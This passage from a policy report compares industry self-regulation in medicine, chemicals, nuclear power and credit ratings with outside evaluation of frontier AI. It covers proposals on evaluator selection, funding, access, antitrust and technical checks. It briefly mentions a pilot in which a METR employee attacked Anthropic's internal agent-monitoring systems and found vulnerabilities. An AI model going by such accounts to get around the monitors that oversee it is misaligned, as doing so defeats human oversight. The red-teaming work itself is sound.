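One of their remedies would transfer easily to AI. They suggest that a sponsor ask the competitor what dose of its drug to use, since the competitor knows the drug best. Similarly, a developer could ask its rival to approve the scaffold and settings before a cross-evaluation starts. If Anthropic had done this, OpenAI might have caught the tool-calling problems in Anthropic's text-only scaffold before they affected the 2025 results.

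### How large the sponsor's advantage is

The antipsychotic trials were a small group, but the pattern is common in medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined evidence from 75 papers on drugs and medical devices. Industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The evidence was too weak to show whether sponsorship affected what studies reported about harmful side effects.

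The usual measures of trial quality did not explain the difference. Industry studies did about as well as others on most measures and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often.

These averages mix different drugs and comparisons, so part of the gap could arise because companies test better products or choose weaker competitors. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addressed this by comparing trials of the same pairs of drugs under different sponsors. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth funded, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

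The table shows, in standard deviations, how much better a drug did on average than the placebo or the least effective drug in the same trial, and how much its manufacturer's involvement added to this.

| Published trials included | Average advantage of a drug | Extra advantage when its maker was involved |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.35 | 0.17 (49%) |
| Pairs of drugs with at least one trial free of company funding | 0.41 | 0.16 (39%) |
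| Industry-funded trials only | 0.30 | 0.25 (83%) |

The effect was largest when Oostrom compared one company's trials with another's, probably because the companies' interests were opposed. If their biases were equal and opposite, a reader could cancel them out by averaging both companies' results, but a reader who saw only one company's results would be badly misled. This is a good argument for cross-evaluations in which both sides publish at the same time, provided they have not agreed to be gentle with each other.

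Oostrom attributes most of the effect to selective publication. Of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, only 23% had results in the data. When Oostrom simulated the missing trials, the sponsor's advantage shrank by 50% to 90%, depending on the number assumed missing. These estimates are rough because nobody knows what most of the unpublished trials found.

Differences in dose, trial length, enrolment and patients explained only about 4% of the effect, although the range of uncertainty ran from below zero to 45%. This seems to conflict with the emphasis Heres and colleagues put on dosage, but about three quarters of Oostrom's data came from antidepressant trials, and the effect for antipsychotics alone was not statistically significant. Oostrom also used one standard measure of success for each type of drug, so a flattering abstract could not affect the result. Dosage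 may matter for some drugs even if missing trials matter more overall.

In 2005 leading medical journals began to require that researchers register a trial before enrolling patients. The sponsor's advantage was smaller after that, and smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones. Registration may not fully explain the difference, since the law and publishing practices were changing at the same time.

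Trial results still very often favour the sponsor's product. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that they did so in 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry (92%), compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. These figures do not measure bias, because the sample includes only the most cited trials and doctors may cite successes more often. Trials with a public full protocol were about as likely to favour the sponsor as those without one. Readers can check a report against a published protocol, but publishing it does not ensure that the original comparison was fair.

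### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Standards bodies that oversee company conduct face a different problem, because outsiders cannot rerun the test. The American chemical industry's main trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies, so the mistakes of careless companies also hurt careful ones.

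Every member of the association had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required reductions in pollution but didn't specify by how much, so companies set their own targets. Each company also assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel members but had never done so for breaching the codes. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was partly responsible, because it often limits how far competitors can punish one another.

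King and Lenox followed about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using official records of toxic emissions, weighted by how dangerous each chemical was. They compared each plant with others of similar size in the same part of the industry. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members, as were large and well-known companies, as one would expect if membership offered protection from criticism.

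King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than other companies. In one analysis members improved more slowly, but that could be because companies with more difficult problems had joined. In a second analysis, which controlled for lasting differences between companies, the effect of membership was not statistically significant. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, point out that the second analysis relied on the few plants whose membership changed and on unreliable production figures, so it could have missed a real effect.

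Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the programme's effect from companies' reasons for joining by using the circumstances of each company's other plants. If local pressure forces a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but the pressure should have no direct effect on its plant in Louisiana. In a working version of the study, which covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, members' plants did not reduce pollution relative to comparable non-members' plants, and some estimates showed an increase.

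The association made outside certification a compulsory part of the programme from 2005. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) compared accidents at 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically significant effect. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. A certifier may also confirm that a company has the required procedures without learning whether they make the plant safer.

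AI developers could have the same difficulty with a standard that only requires a safety framework, an internal review and an outside evaluator. Members that did the minimum would then look the same to the public as those that did more. The Frontier Model Forum's entry conditions are of this type because they cover a company's practices and commitments, not how safe its models are. A standard that included test results would be harder to meet with paperwork alone.

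### Confidential reviews of nuclear power stations

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, the year of the accident at Three Mile Island. As in the chemical industry, one company's accident threatened all the others. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

INPO regularly sends teams to inspect each power station. The teams include experienced staff from other operators, who know what good practice looks like and can take ideas back to their own companies. INPO gives the station a rating and discusses poor performance with chief executives, but does not publish its reports. Operators can therefore admit mistakes with less fear of bad publicity.

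Other organisations give these private reviews force. The industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, so a bad review can cost a member money. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown its assessment of a member to the regulator, which then carried out an inspection and, in one case, ordered a shutdown. Members take this threat seriously even if INPO rarely uses it.

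American reactors became much more reliable, going from less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 to about 90% by the early 2000s. INPO probably contributed, but stricter regulation, better equipment and changes in the electricity market are also plausible causes. Nearly all operators joined INPO at about the same time, so there is no comparison group. In this respect, the evidence that INPO succeeded is weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care failed.

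INPO's members also risked less by being frank, because many were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers and could not easily profit from one another's secrets. AI developers do compete, and no regulator comparable to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can act on a confidential warning from their association. Even a successful AI version of INPO would publish few findings, since the system depends partly on confidentiality.

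### Evaluators that compete for customers

In bond ratings and vehicle inspections, the evaluator does not make a competing product, but it can lose business if it is strict. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's continued to charge investors for corporate ratings until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, found that Moody's gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's while only Moody's charged issuers. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

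This is fairly strong evidence that the source of payment matters, because the agencies were rating the same bonds and a general improvement in the economy would have affected both sets of ratings. The higher ratings may not have been wrong, since Standard & Poor's could have been too strict before. However, its ratings rose mainly for bonds that promised larger fees or had lower credit quality, where the temptation to please the issuer was presumably greatest.

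More competition between rating agencies does not necessarily make ratings more reliable. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch. As Fitch's market share rose, the two established agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default. This fits the theory that issuers shop around for a favourable rating.

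In New York State, private garages carry out the compulsory vehicle emissions test, and drivers choose the garage. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of vehicles, and they were more likely to lose a customer whose vehicle failed. The law limited what garages could charge, so leniency was one of the few ways to attract customers.

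AI evaluators such as METR and the British institute do not depend on fees from developers, so they are less exposed to this pressure. That pressure could grow if the law or customers required every developer to hire an outside evaluator but let the developer choose which one, because evaluators could then win more business by being known as easy to satisfy.

### Conditions that separate the better bodies from the others

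Competition has opposite effects in these industries because the companies compete for different things. Computer makers check their competitors' results, so they gain by finding mistakes. Rating agencies and garages compete for business from the customers they check, which gives them a reason to overlook problems. AI developers that evaluate each other's models are closer to the computer makers, while an evaluator that a developer selects and pays is closer to a garage.

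A competitor with a reason to object to a result also needs evidence to support the objection. MLPerf reviewers have the code and can point to the line that breaks a rule. A drug company that disputes a rival's trial often has to pay for another one, which may take years. King and Lenox used official emissions data to compare members of Responsible Care with other companies, so they didn't have to rely on the members' own assessments. AI developers have no such independent evidence about a rival's unreleased model.

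The consequences of a bad finding also differ. SPEC can mark a result as invalid, and INPO can turn to an insurer and a regulator, while the chemical association mostly offered help. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King argues that effective programmes have clear, impartial evaluation and an outside threat to discipline their members. MLPerf suggests that customers can provide this threat instead of a government, because they may distrust a computer maker that avoids the common tests. That works when customers care about what is measured, but it is less clear how many would leave an AI developer over a risk that falls mostly on other people.

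None of these conditions deals with missing results, which remain a problem even in computing. The drug trials suggest that a public register can reduce the problem, because readers can see that a trial took place even if nobody published the outcome.

The cases are too few and too different to show which condition matters most. INPO differs from Responsible Care in its inspections, its insurer, its regulator, the number of its members and how much they compete. Any one of these differences, or several together, could explain INPO's better record. The change in who paid Standard & Poor's is easier to interpret, because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout and did not change who paid it.

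## Rules on who selects, pays and publishes

A developer that invites an outside evaluation usually chooses the evaluator, decides what access the evaluator gets, reviews the evaluator's text and decides what to do about a bad result. It often pays for the evaluation too. Several proposals from 2026 would give some of these decisions to someone else. Nobody has tried most of these proposals on AI developers, so the case for them relies on experience in other industries, economic reasoning and a few pilots.

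### Choosing the evaluator

A developer cannot choose a lenient evaluator if someone else makes the choice. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes this arrangement for licensed bodies that would check whether an AI system meets set requirements. These bodies would bid for each job by submitting a test plan. A committee with fixed terms would first reject bidders that lacked the necessary skills or security, then compare prices. The developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but could not name a replacement.

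Suppose four evaluators have an 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% chance of catching a flaw. A developer that wants a clean report will pick the weakest, which misses the flaw 80% of the time. Random assignment raises the average chance of catching it to 50%, even if no evaluator improves. Evaluators may also become stricter once being lenient no longer helps them get work, as pollution auditors in Gujarat did under reforms that included random assignment.

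Developers can reasonably object that a committee may choose badly, since a team skilled at hacking may know little about biological weapons. Kalkar and colleagues would license each organisation only for specific kinds of work and let specialists bid together. This would help match evaluators to the work but would not create more of them. For some years a committee may find only one or two qualified bidders for the hardest jobs, and letting it assign the evaluator will then do little except remove the developer's veto.

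Other rules concern the evaluator's own interests. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has set minimum conditions for credible assessments inside developers (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). Kalkar and colleagues endorse a 2025 proposal by Stosz and colleagues that nobody should evaluate a company in which they or an immediate family member holds shares. They would also bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess. A company like Gray Swan, which ranks developers and sells them services, might have to give up one of the two businesses.

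*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds compulsory disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. A waiting period shrinks the pool of qualified auditors, because many of the people who understand these models work for the companies that build them. It also doesn't change the fact that evaluators and developers' staff often have the same friends and the same ideas about which risks matter. Kalkar and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to control for that.

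### Paying the evaluator

Kalkar and colleagues propose a law requiring developers to pay into a common fund in advance, on a sliding scale. An administrator independent of both developers and evaluators would pay for completed stages of work. An evaluator would earn no more for a favourable result or for finding extra failures. Part of the money would go into a reserve for retests, which neither the developers nor the original evaluator could block.

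The model for these rules is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created in 2002 to supervise the auditors of listed companies. The listed companies must pay its fees, and the government can take legal action if they refuse. Drug companies have also paid fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992. The Health Effects Institute is a closer parallel to a joint evaluation. It studies the harm from air pollution with money from the US government and the world's vehicle makers, and its scientific committees review projects independently of both funders.

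A voluntary fund could start sooner. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the Frontier Model Forum convene its founding members to provide the first money. But if one developer provided $20 million of such a fund's $60 million annual budget and left after a harsh report, the fund would lose a third of its money for testing everyone. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove content, has a milder form of this problem. Meta cannot take back the $130 million it put into a trust for the board, but the board still needs periodic top-ups from Meta to survive.

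A compulsory fee prevents this kind of exit, though developers could still lobby over the budget's size. Kalkar and colleagues would have a publicly accountable body approve the budget, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, does for the PCAOB. This would replace pressure from companies with political pressure, which can also suppress findings, as NIST's unpublished red-teaming report suggests. Chowdhury's organisation, Humane Intelligence, could gain work from a guaranteed fund, but the bond ratings and the Gujarat trial independently support the argument against letting developers pay directly.

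### Setting the evaluator's access

A pooled fund does not help an evaluator that needs the developer's permission to see a model. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators receive the same access as the developer's own staff who do similar risk assessments. A developer that refused a request would have to give its reasons.

In a March 2026 pilot, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. Restricted access hampered the later investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The evaluators could not query the OpenAI model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

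Because giving reasons does not settle a dispute, Kalkar and colleagues propose binding arbitration. The evaluator would record, before testing starts, which evidence it needs and why. A developer that objected would have to offer an alternative, and an arbitrator would then decide. The European Union's Digital Services Act has a comparable procedure for researchers who request data from large online platforms.

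Evaluators could also report "insufficient evidence" as a separate result. If a developer passes seven checks and withholds the evidence for three others, the report would then say "seven passed, three could not be assessed" rather than "seven passed, none failed", which looks like a perfect record. The developer would therefore gain less by withholding evidence.

Brundage and colleagues want every audit to carry a label showing how deeply the auditor could investigate. They define four AI Assurance Levels.

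| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice; the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides | Recommended now for all developers of advanced models |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a look at risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust across systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
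| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The labels would prevent the common mistake of treating all audits as equivalent. Two developers can both announce that they have passed an audit, even if one auditor read documents for a week and the other inspected live systems for months. But a level measures the depth of the audit, not the safety of the company, and companies may well blur the difference in their marketing. Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators that would benefit from demand for deeper audits.

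The strongest reason to limit evaluators' access is to protect confidential information. The Frontier Model Forum says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to the developer. Apollo Research (2026) replies that without deeper access, evaluators may soon be unable to verify claims about the risk of losing control of AI. Each side has an obvious interest in its position. Supervised on-site work addresses much of the security concern, since evaluators can inspect sensitive material without taking it away.

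*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models without any agreement risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats. A legal safe harbour would protect them if they act in good faith. Brundage and colleagues support one on the condition that researchers follow established good practice, so that attackers cannot gain protection by calling themselves testers. A safe harbour would also make it easier for uninvited outsiders to retest the models in a joint evaluation.

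### Approving the text

Charnock and colleagues would let the developer read a draft and remove narrowly defined sensitive information. The evaluator would control everything else and state whether any removal affected its conclusions. Anthropic's October terms for METR are already close to this. The proposal adds a detailed public report at least every three months. A fixed schedule makes it harder for a developer to delay bad news until after a launch, because people would notice a missing report.

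Kalkar and colleagues propose giving different readers different amounts of information. The developer and an oversight body would receive the full report, including confidential material, as would a regulator or court when the developer had something to correct. The public would get a standard statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limits, along with anonymous findings combined from many evaluations.

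Unlike ordinary redaction, this ensures that someone with authority over the evaluator always sees the evidence. But the public may learn less than from a detailed quarterly report. A short statement of the overall result also resembles the pass certificate that, according to economic theory, a certifier concerned about its income would issue. The two proposals could be combined, with the evaluator publishing a detailed report and an oversight body keeping the unedited version.

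The plan by Kalkar and colleagues would let developers dispute a technical finding before a panel of other evaluators. Any disagreement the panel could not resolve would stay visible in the record, unlike one in a private exchange of drafts.

Even an accurate report goes out of date. Leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, so a quarterly report may describe a model that already has a successor. Brundage and colleagues propose that each report list the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and that the conclusions be withdrawn automatically when those conditions change.

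### Deciding what follows a bad result

The developer normally decides alone whether a bad result should delay a release. Charnock and colleagues propose making a senior employee formally responsible for responding to such results. Serious or unresolved problems would then go to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the worst would go to a government agency if the company's own procedures failed. The developer would also publish a list of the recommendations it intended to follow.

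Kalkar and colleagues insist that evaluators supply evidence and leave the consequences to regulators, courts, insurers and buyers. An evaluator that could block a product would face far more pressure over each finding. But this arrangement works only if a regulator, court, insurer or buyer is able and willing to act. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress set the threshold for government action at an "imminent catastrophic risk" that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. Most of the failures that joint evaluations have found so far would fall well below that threshold.

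Heavy penalties could make developers less frank. INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, keeps its reviews confidential for this reason. Access rules that require developers to share evidence can offset part of this effect, because developers then cannot protect themselves by staying quiet. But these rules will not make employees volunteer undocumented suspicions.

Legal benefits can also distort findings. Connecticut's new pilot programme lets a company that passes an assessment use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. A pass is therefore worth money to the developer, which makes the choice of evaluator more important.

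### What the Accord and the new laws require

| Measure | Legal status | Outside check | Who may carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary; signed 29 September 2026 | External auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | An independent auditor or evaluator |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Yearly audit of large developers from 2028 | A "competent" and "financially independent" auditor |
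| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | None required | Organisations that the state designates, by 2028 |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill, introduced July 2026 | Assessment of very large developers every six months | Organisations licensed through the Commerce Department |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Audit every six months | Organisations licensed mainly by the government's AI testing centre |

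The Accord has the earliest deadlines and the weakest legal force. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems. President Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves".

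On 3 December the signatories also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a first meeting of the board committee by the same day. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The reported commitments also let each company choose its auditor and do not require it to publish the auditor's findings.

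The Illinois law makes the audit mandatory. But the developer must "retain" the auditor, so it still chooses and pays the auditor. The requirement of financial independence presumably rules out an auditor that the developer owns, but not one that hopes to be hired again next year. The audit covers compliance with the law's requirements, which include publishing a safety framework. As with Responsible Care in the chemical industry, a company could comply fully with a framework that requires little of it.

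The FRONTIER AI Act would add a government licence for evaluators and require assessments twice as often as the Illinois law. A developer that releases a model every two months would release about three between assessments, compared with six under the Illinois law. The bill has sponsors from both parties, but they will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

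The Great American Act draft would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This could attract evaluators to a field that badly needs them, but it would also remove much of the deterrent to careless or lenient reports. A better compromise would protect only evaluators who follow their published plan.

California's law creates a supply of approved evaluators but does not require developers to use one. A separate California law requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

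### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

While legislators work on audits, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing an industry body. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that their talks began before Amodei publicly called for coordination in September 2026. The fullest account of the plan is 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's later reporting. The body would support outside tests before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their voluntary promises, and certify auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it should test models itself or how it would share that work with the government's testing centre, which some of them think has too few resources.

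The three companies modelled the plan on FINRA, the body that regulates US brokers, but the resemblance is limited so far.

| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | The SEC approves its rules and hears appeals | None |
| Membership | Compulsory for most firms that deal with the public | Undecided |
| Enforcement | Fines, suspensions and expulsion | Not set out |

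FINRA's power comes largely from the law that requires brokers to join. A broker that FINRA expels generally cannot go on serving the public, whereas an AI developer that left the Authority could keep selling its models. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) found no enforcement powers in the published accounts, though expulsion would have some force if customers or insurers insisted on membership.

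The companies originally wanted a body with federal oversight. According to 李, the White House drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry first. Meta therefore reportedly opposed the government-backed version, and its position on the private one is unclear. The planners do not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or most developers of open models, though the Authority could include them later if their models became capable enough.

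Certifying auditors would give the Authority more influence than its other reported tasks would. If the developers controlled its board, they would jointly decide who was fit to audit them, and a strict auditor could lose access to all of them. Brundage and colleagues would give this job to a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", with standards that need government approval. Beth Barnes of METR is among the people under discussion for scientific adviser, so she could end up advising a body that certifies METR. The planners had not approached everyone on their list.

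The companies hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early 2027. As far as is publicly known, it had not launched by early December.

### Expertise against entrenchment

Supporters of industry bodies can argue that they are well informed and fast. Developers' staff know how their models fail, and much of that knowledge is never published. An industry body could revise a test within weeks, while the Illinois audits do not begin until 2028. By then, the leading developers will probably have replaced their current models several times. The American testing centre has a small budget and could hardly do all the work alone.

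Critics reply that the largest companies would write rules that suit themselves. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI. 李 reports that some in the industry fear the Authority could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models, who might have little say in its standards. Smaller companies have made a similar complaint about the government. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that they were unhappy in August that the federal testing framework was not public.

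Cost alone can favour large companies. Suppose an evaluation costs $2 million and a developer releases six models a year. The total of $12 million is 0.12% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion, but 20% for one with revenue of $60 million. Sliding-scale fees would narrow this gap. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER AI Act avoid most of it by covering only large developers.

Even with exemptions, there is reason to worry about who writes the tests. A standard might require a developer to monitor every user and withdraw a faulty model within hours. A company can do this if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it lets people download the model. The rule may be justified if downloadable models are more dangerous, but three companies that mostly sell access to closed models should not decide alone whether they are. These companies could contribute their knowledge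 of testing without holding a majority on the board that decides which models must pass.

### Antitrust limits on agreements between rivals

US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to use the same test is usually fairly safe, because buyers benefit from comparable results and each company still decides what to sell. The legal risk grows when companies agree on what to do with the results. For example, three developers who promise one another not to release any model that scores below a threshold have jointly limited what customers can buy. Developers may also learn each other's launch dates while arranging the tests.

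A safety purpose is not an automatic defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down engineers' ban on competitive bidding and rejected their argument that price competition would endanger the public. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), it held a nonprofit standards body liable after a volunteer on its boiler committee, whose employer made a competing device, helped make a rival's product look unsafe. A body that lets developers' staff interpret safety rules for competitors could face similar liability.

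A minimum standard that competitors agree on can also become a maximum. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers that agreed on one level of protection against jailbreaks could likewise lose their reason to exceed it.

Developers lost their main general guidance in December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. A company with a specific plan can still ask the department for a business review letter or the commission for an advisory opinion. A favourable answer gives the agency's current view of the plan, but a competitor can still sue for three times its losses. Encouragement from the White House does not give the companies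 immunity either, since the Supreme Court held in 1940 that informal approval by officials is not enough.

A 2004 law already gives standards organisations partial protection from competition claims. Courts must weigh a standard's benefits against its harm to competition, and an organisation that has notified the agencies has to pay a successful plaintiff only for actual losses. The protection does not cover the companies that take part, and to qualify, an organisation must be open, balance different interests and allow appeals. A Standards Authority controlled by three developers might not meet those conditions.

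A safe harbour written for AI could go further by listing what competitors may do together. It might let them share vulnerabilities, agree on test methods and publish results once they had filed their rules with an agency. It would not cover discussion of prices or customers, and a joint release threshold would need separate government approval. A group that shut out a qualified competitor would lose its protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 created a narrower exemption for exchanges about cyber threats. Government approval of rules has also shielded securities regulators like FINRA from much of antitrust law, so the Standards Authority has a practical reason to want the federal oversight it now lacks.

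Developers can avoid much of the legal risk by making commitments separately. Amodei described Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators as unilateral, and a company that adopts an independent body's threshold on its own has made no agreement with a rival. But it has no assurance that competitors will do the same. If it would lose customers by delaying two months, it may want the kind of mutual promise that antitrust law makes risky.

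## Technical checks on a joint finding

Readers can judge a joint finding on more than the two companies' word. Several checks can show whether a measurement was accurate, whether results are missing, or whether the wording fits the result, but no single check covers all three.

| Check | What it helps to establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Registering tests and analysis in advance | Whether results are missing; whether the conclusion shifted to suit them | Whether the tests were any good |
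| Held-out test items | Accuracy: the model had not seen the questions | Missing results and wording |
| A scaffold agreed with the tested developer | Accuracy: the set-up suited the model | Missing results and wording |
| Graders that do not know the model's identity | Accuracy: names did not sway the scores | Bias towards a familiar style; missing results; wording |
| Human review of a random sample | Accuracy of the automated grades | Missing tests; wording |
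| Planted faults | Accuracy: how many faults the evaluator overlooks | Usually, whether it publishes those it finds |
| Back-checks of findings | Accuracy, and whether the wording is too soft or too harsh | Findings that nobody wrote down |
| Sealed records | Whether anyone changed or dropped something later | Whether the record was true to begin with |

### Registering the tests in advance

Evaluators preregister a study by writing down what they will test, and how they will analyse the results, before collecting any data. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governmental members, describes a demanding version in which evaluators approve the experiments and a draft of the report before setting up the model. A draft with blanks for the numbers leaves them less room to choose flattering words later. A public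 register, like those used for drug trials, also lets readers see which results are missing.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, requires a report to state what results would have significantly changed its conclusion. For example, a developer that calls its model safe because the model scored 40% would have to state the score at which it would have called the model dangerous. For full credit, the report must also state whether the evaluators had registered that interpretation beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party.

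Preregistration is a weaker safeguard in AI than in medicine. A drug company cannot see a trial's results before it enrols patients, but anyone can run a public model a hundred times and then register the version of the test that gave the best result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) asks researchers to disclose how many prompts they tried and on which models, and to fix the grader's prompt and version in advance. Outsiders mostly cannot verify these disclosures.

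Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a stricter rule in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. Researchers register the whole experiment, then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards, which they cannot have tried in advance. Thomas and colleagues tested the rule with 11 set-ups and 20 models on two tasks with known answers. In one task, the models had to spot AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, when there should have been none. Set-ups that produced a false result on one model did not do so on the next in 73.9% of cases in one task and 72.7% in the other. In the preregistered part of the study, six of seven misleading set-ups did not produce a false result on the new model.

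About a quarter of the false results would have survived, and neither task was a safety test. But the rule would suit a cross-evaluation well, because each developer could file its tests now and run them on the other's next release.

### Secret questions and secret models

A registered test can still mislead if the model has already seen the questions. Xu and colleagues (2024) found strong evidence of leaked test data for roughly half of the 31 models they examined. Evaluators can also tune their prompts to the test questions, and the government network considers this one of the most common and serious mistakes. It recommends using a handful of items for exploration, typically 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score.

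Scoring only held-out items makes the result less precise. If evaluators keep 50 items from a set of 250 for the final score, a measured failure rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The network notes that the number of items held out matters more than the percentage.

Questions are harder to keep secret when the developer will not hand over its model and the test has to run on its servers. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, tried to solve this with a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the owner of the computer cannot read it. The procedure has five main steps:

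1. The enclave issues a signed fingerprint of the software it is running.
2. Both sides check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed on.
3. The developer sends in its model and the evaluator its questions, both encrypted.
4. The enclave runs the test once both sides have approved the code.
5. It releases the results and shuts down.

The trial used Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and reserve prompts from AILuminate. No model had processed these prompts before. Staff of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, decrypted and graded the answers.

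Trask and colleagues, about half of whom work for Google, showed that the procedure can run, but they published no safety scores. They were open about the procedure's gaps. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code because some of it was proprietary. The enclave was in Google's cloud, and Google's services helped to verify the fingerprint. AVERI accepted these terms, but it still had to trust Google, whose model it was testing.

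Cost may no longer be the main obstacle. Running a model in an earlier prototype, *Attestable Audits* (2025), cost 2.2 times as much as running it on ordinary processors and 21.7 times as much as running it on graphics chips. Trask and colleagues say their system adds less than 5% in extra computing, and that legal agreements and code review now take the most effort.

### What happened when governments repeated each other's tests

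In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes gave the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B, the same school mathematics problems. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), Singapore measured an accuracy of 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%. The three teams shared their code and logs and found that their programs read the answers differently and set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

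None of these institutes had a product to defend, and grade-school arithmetic is among the easiest AI tasks to grade. A five-point gap between two rival developers' results is therefore poor evidence of bias until someone has compared their code.

The teams also tested reading comprehension, where the differences between them were deliberate. The US team spent more time on its prompts and scored 82.7, against 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for the UK. None of these scores is wrong, since the prompts measured different things. Under the network's later guidance, evaluators should score every model's answers by the same rules, but they may adapt the prompts to each model if they want to know the most it can do.

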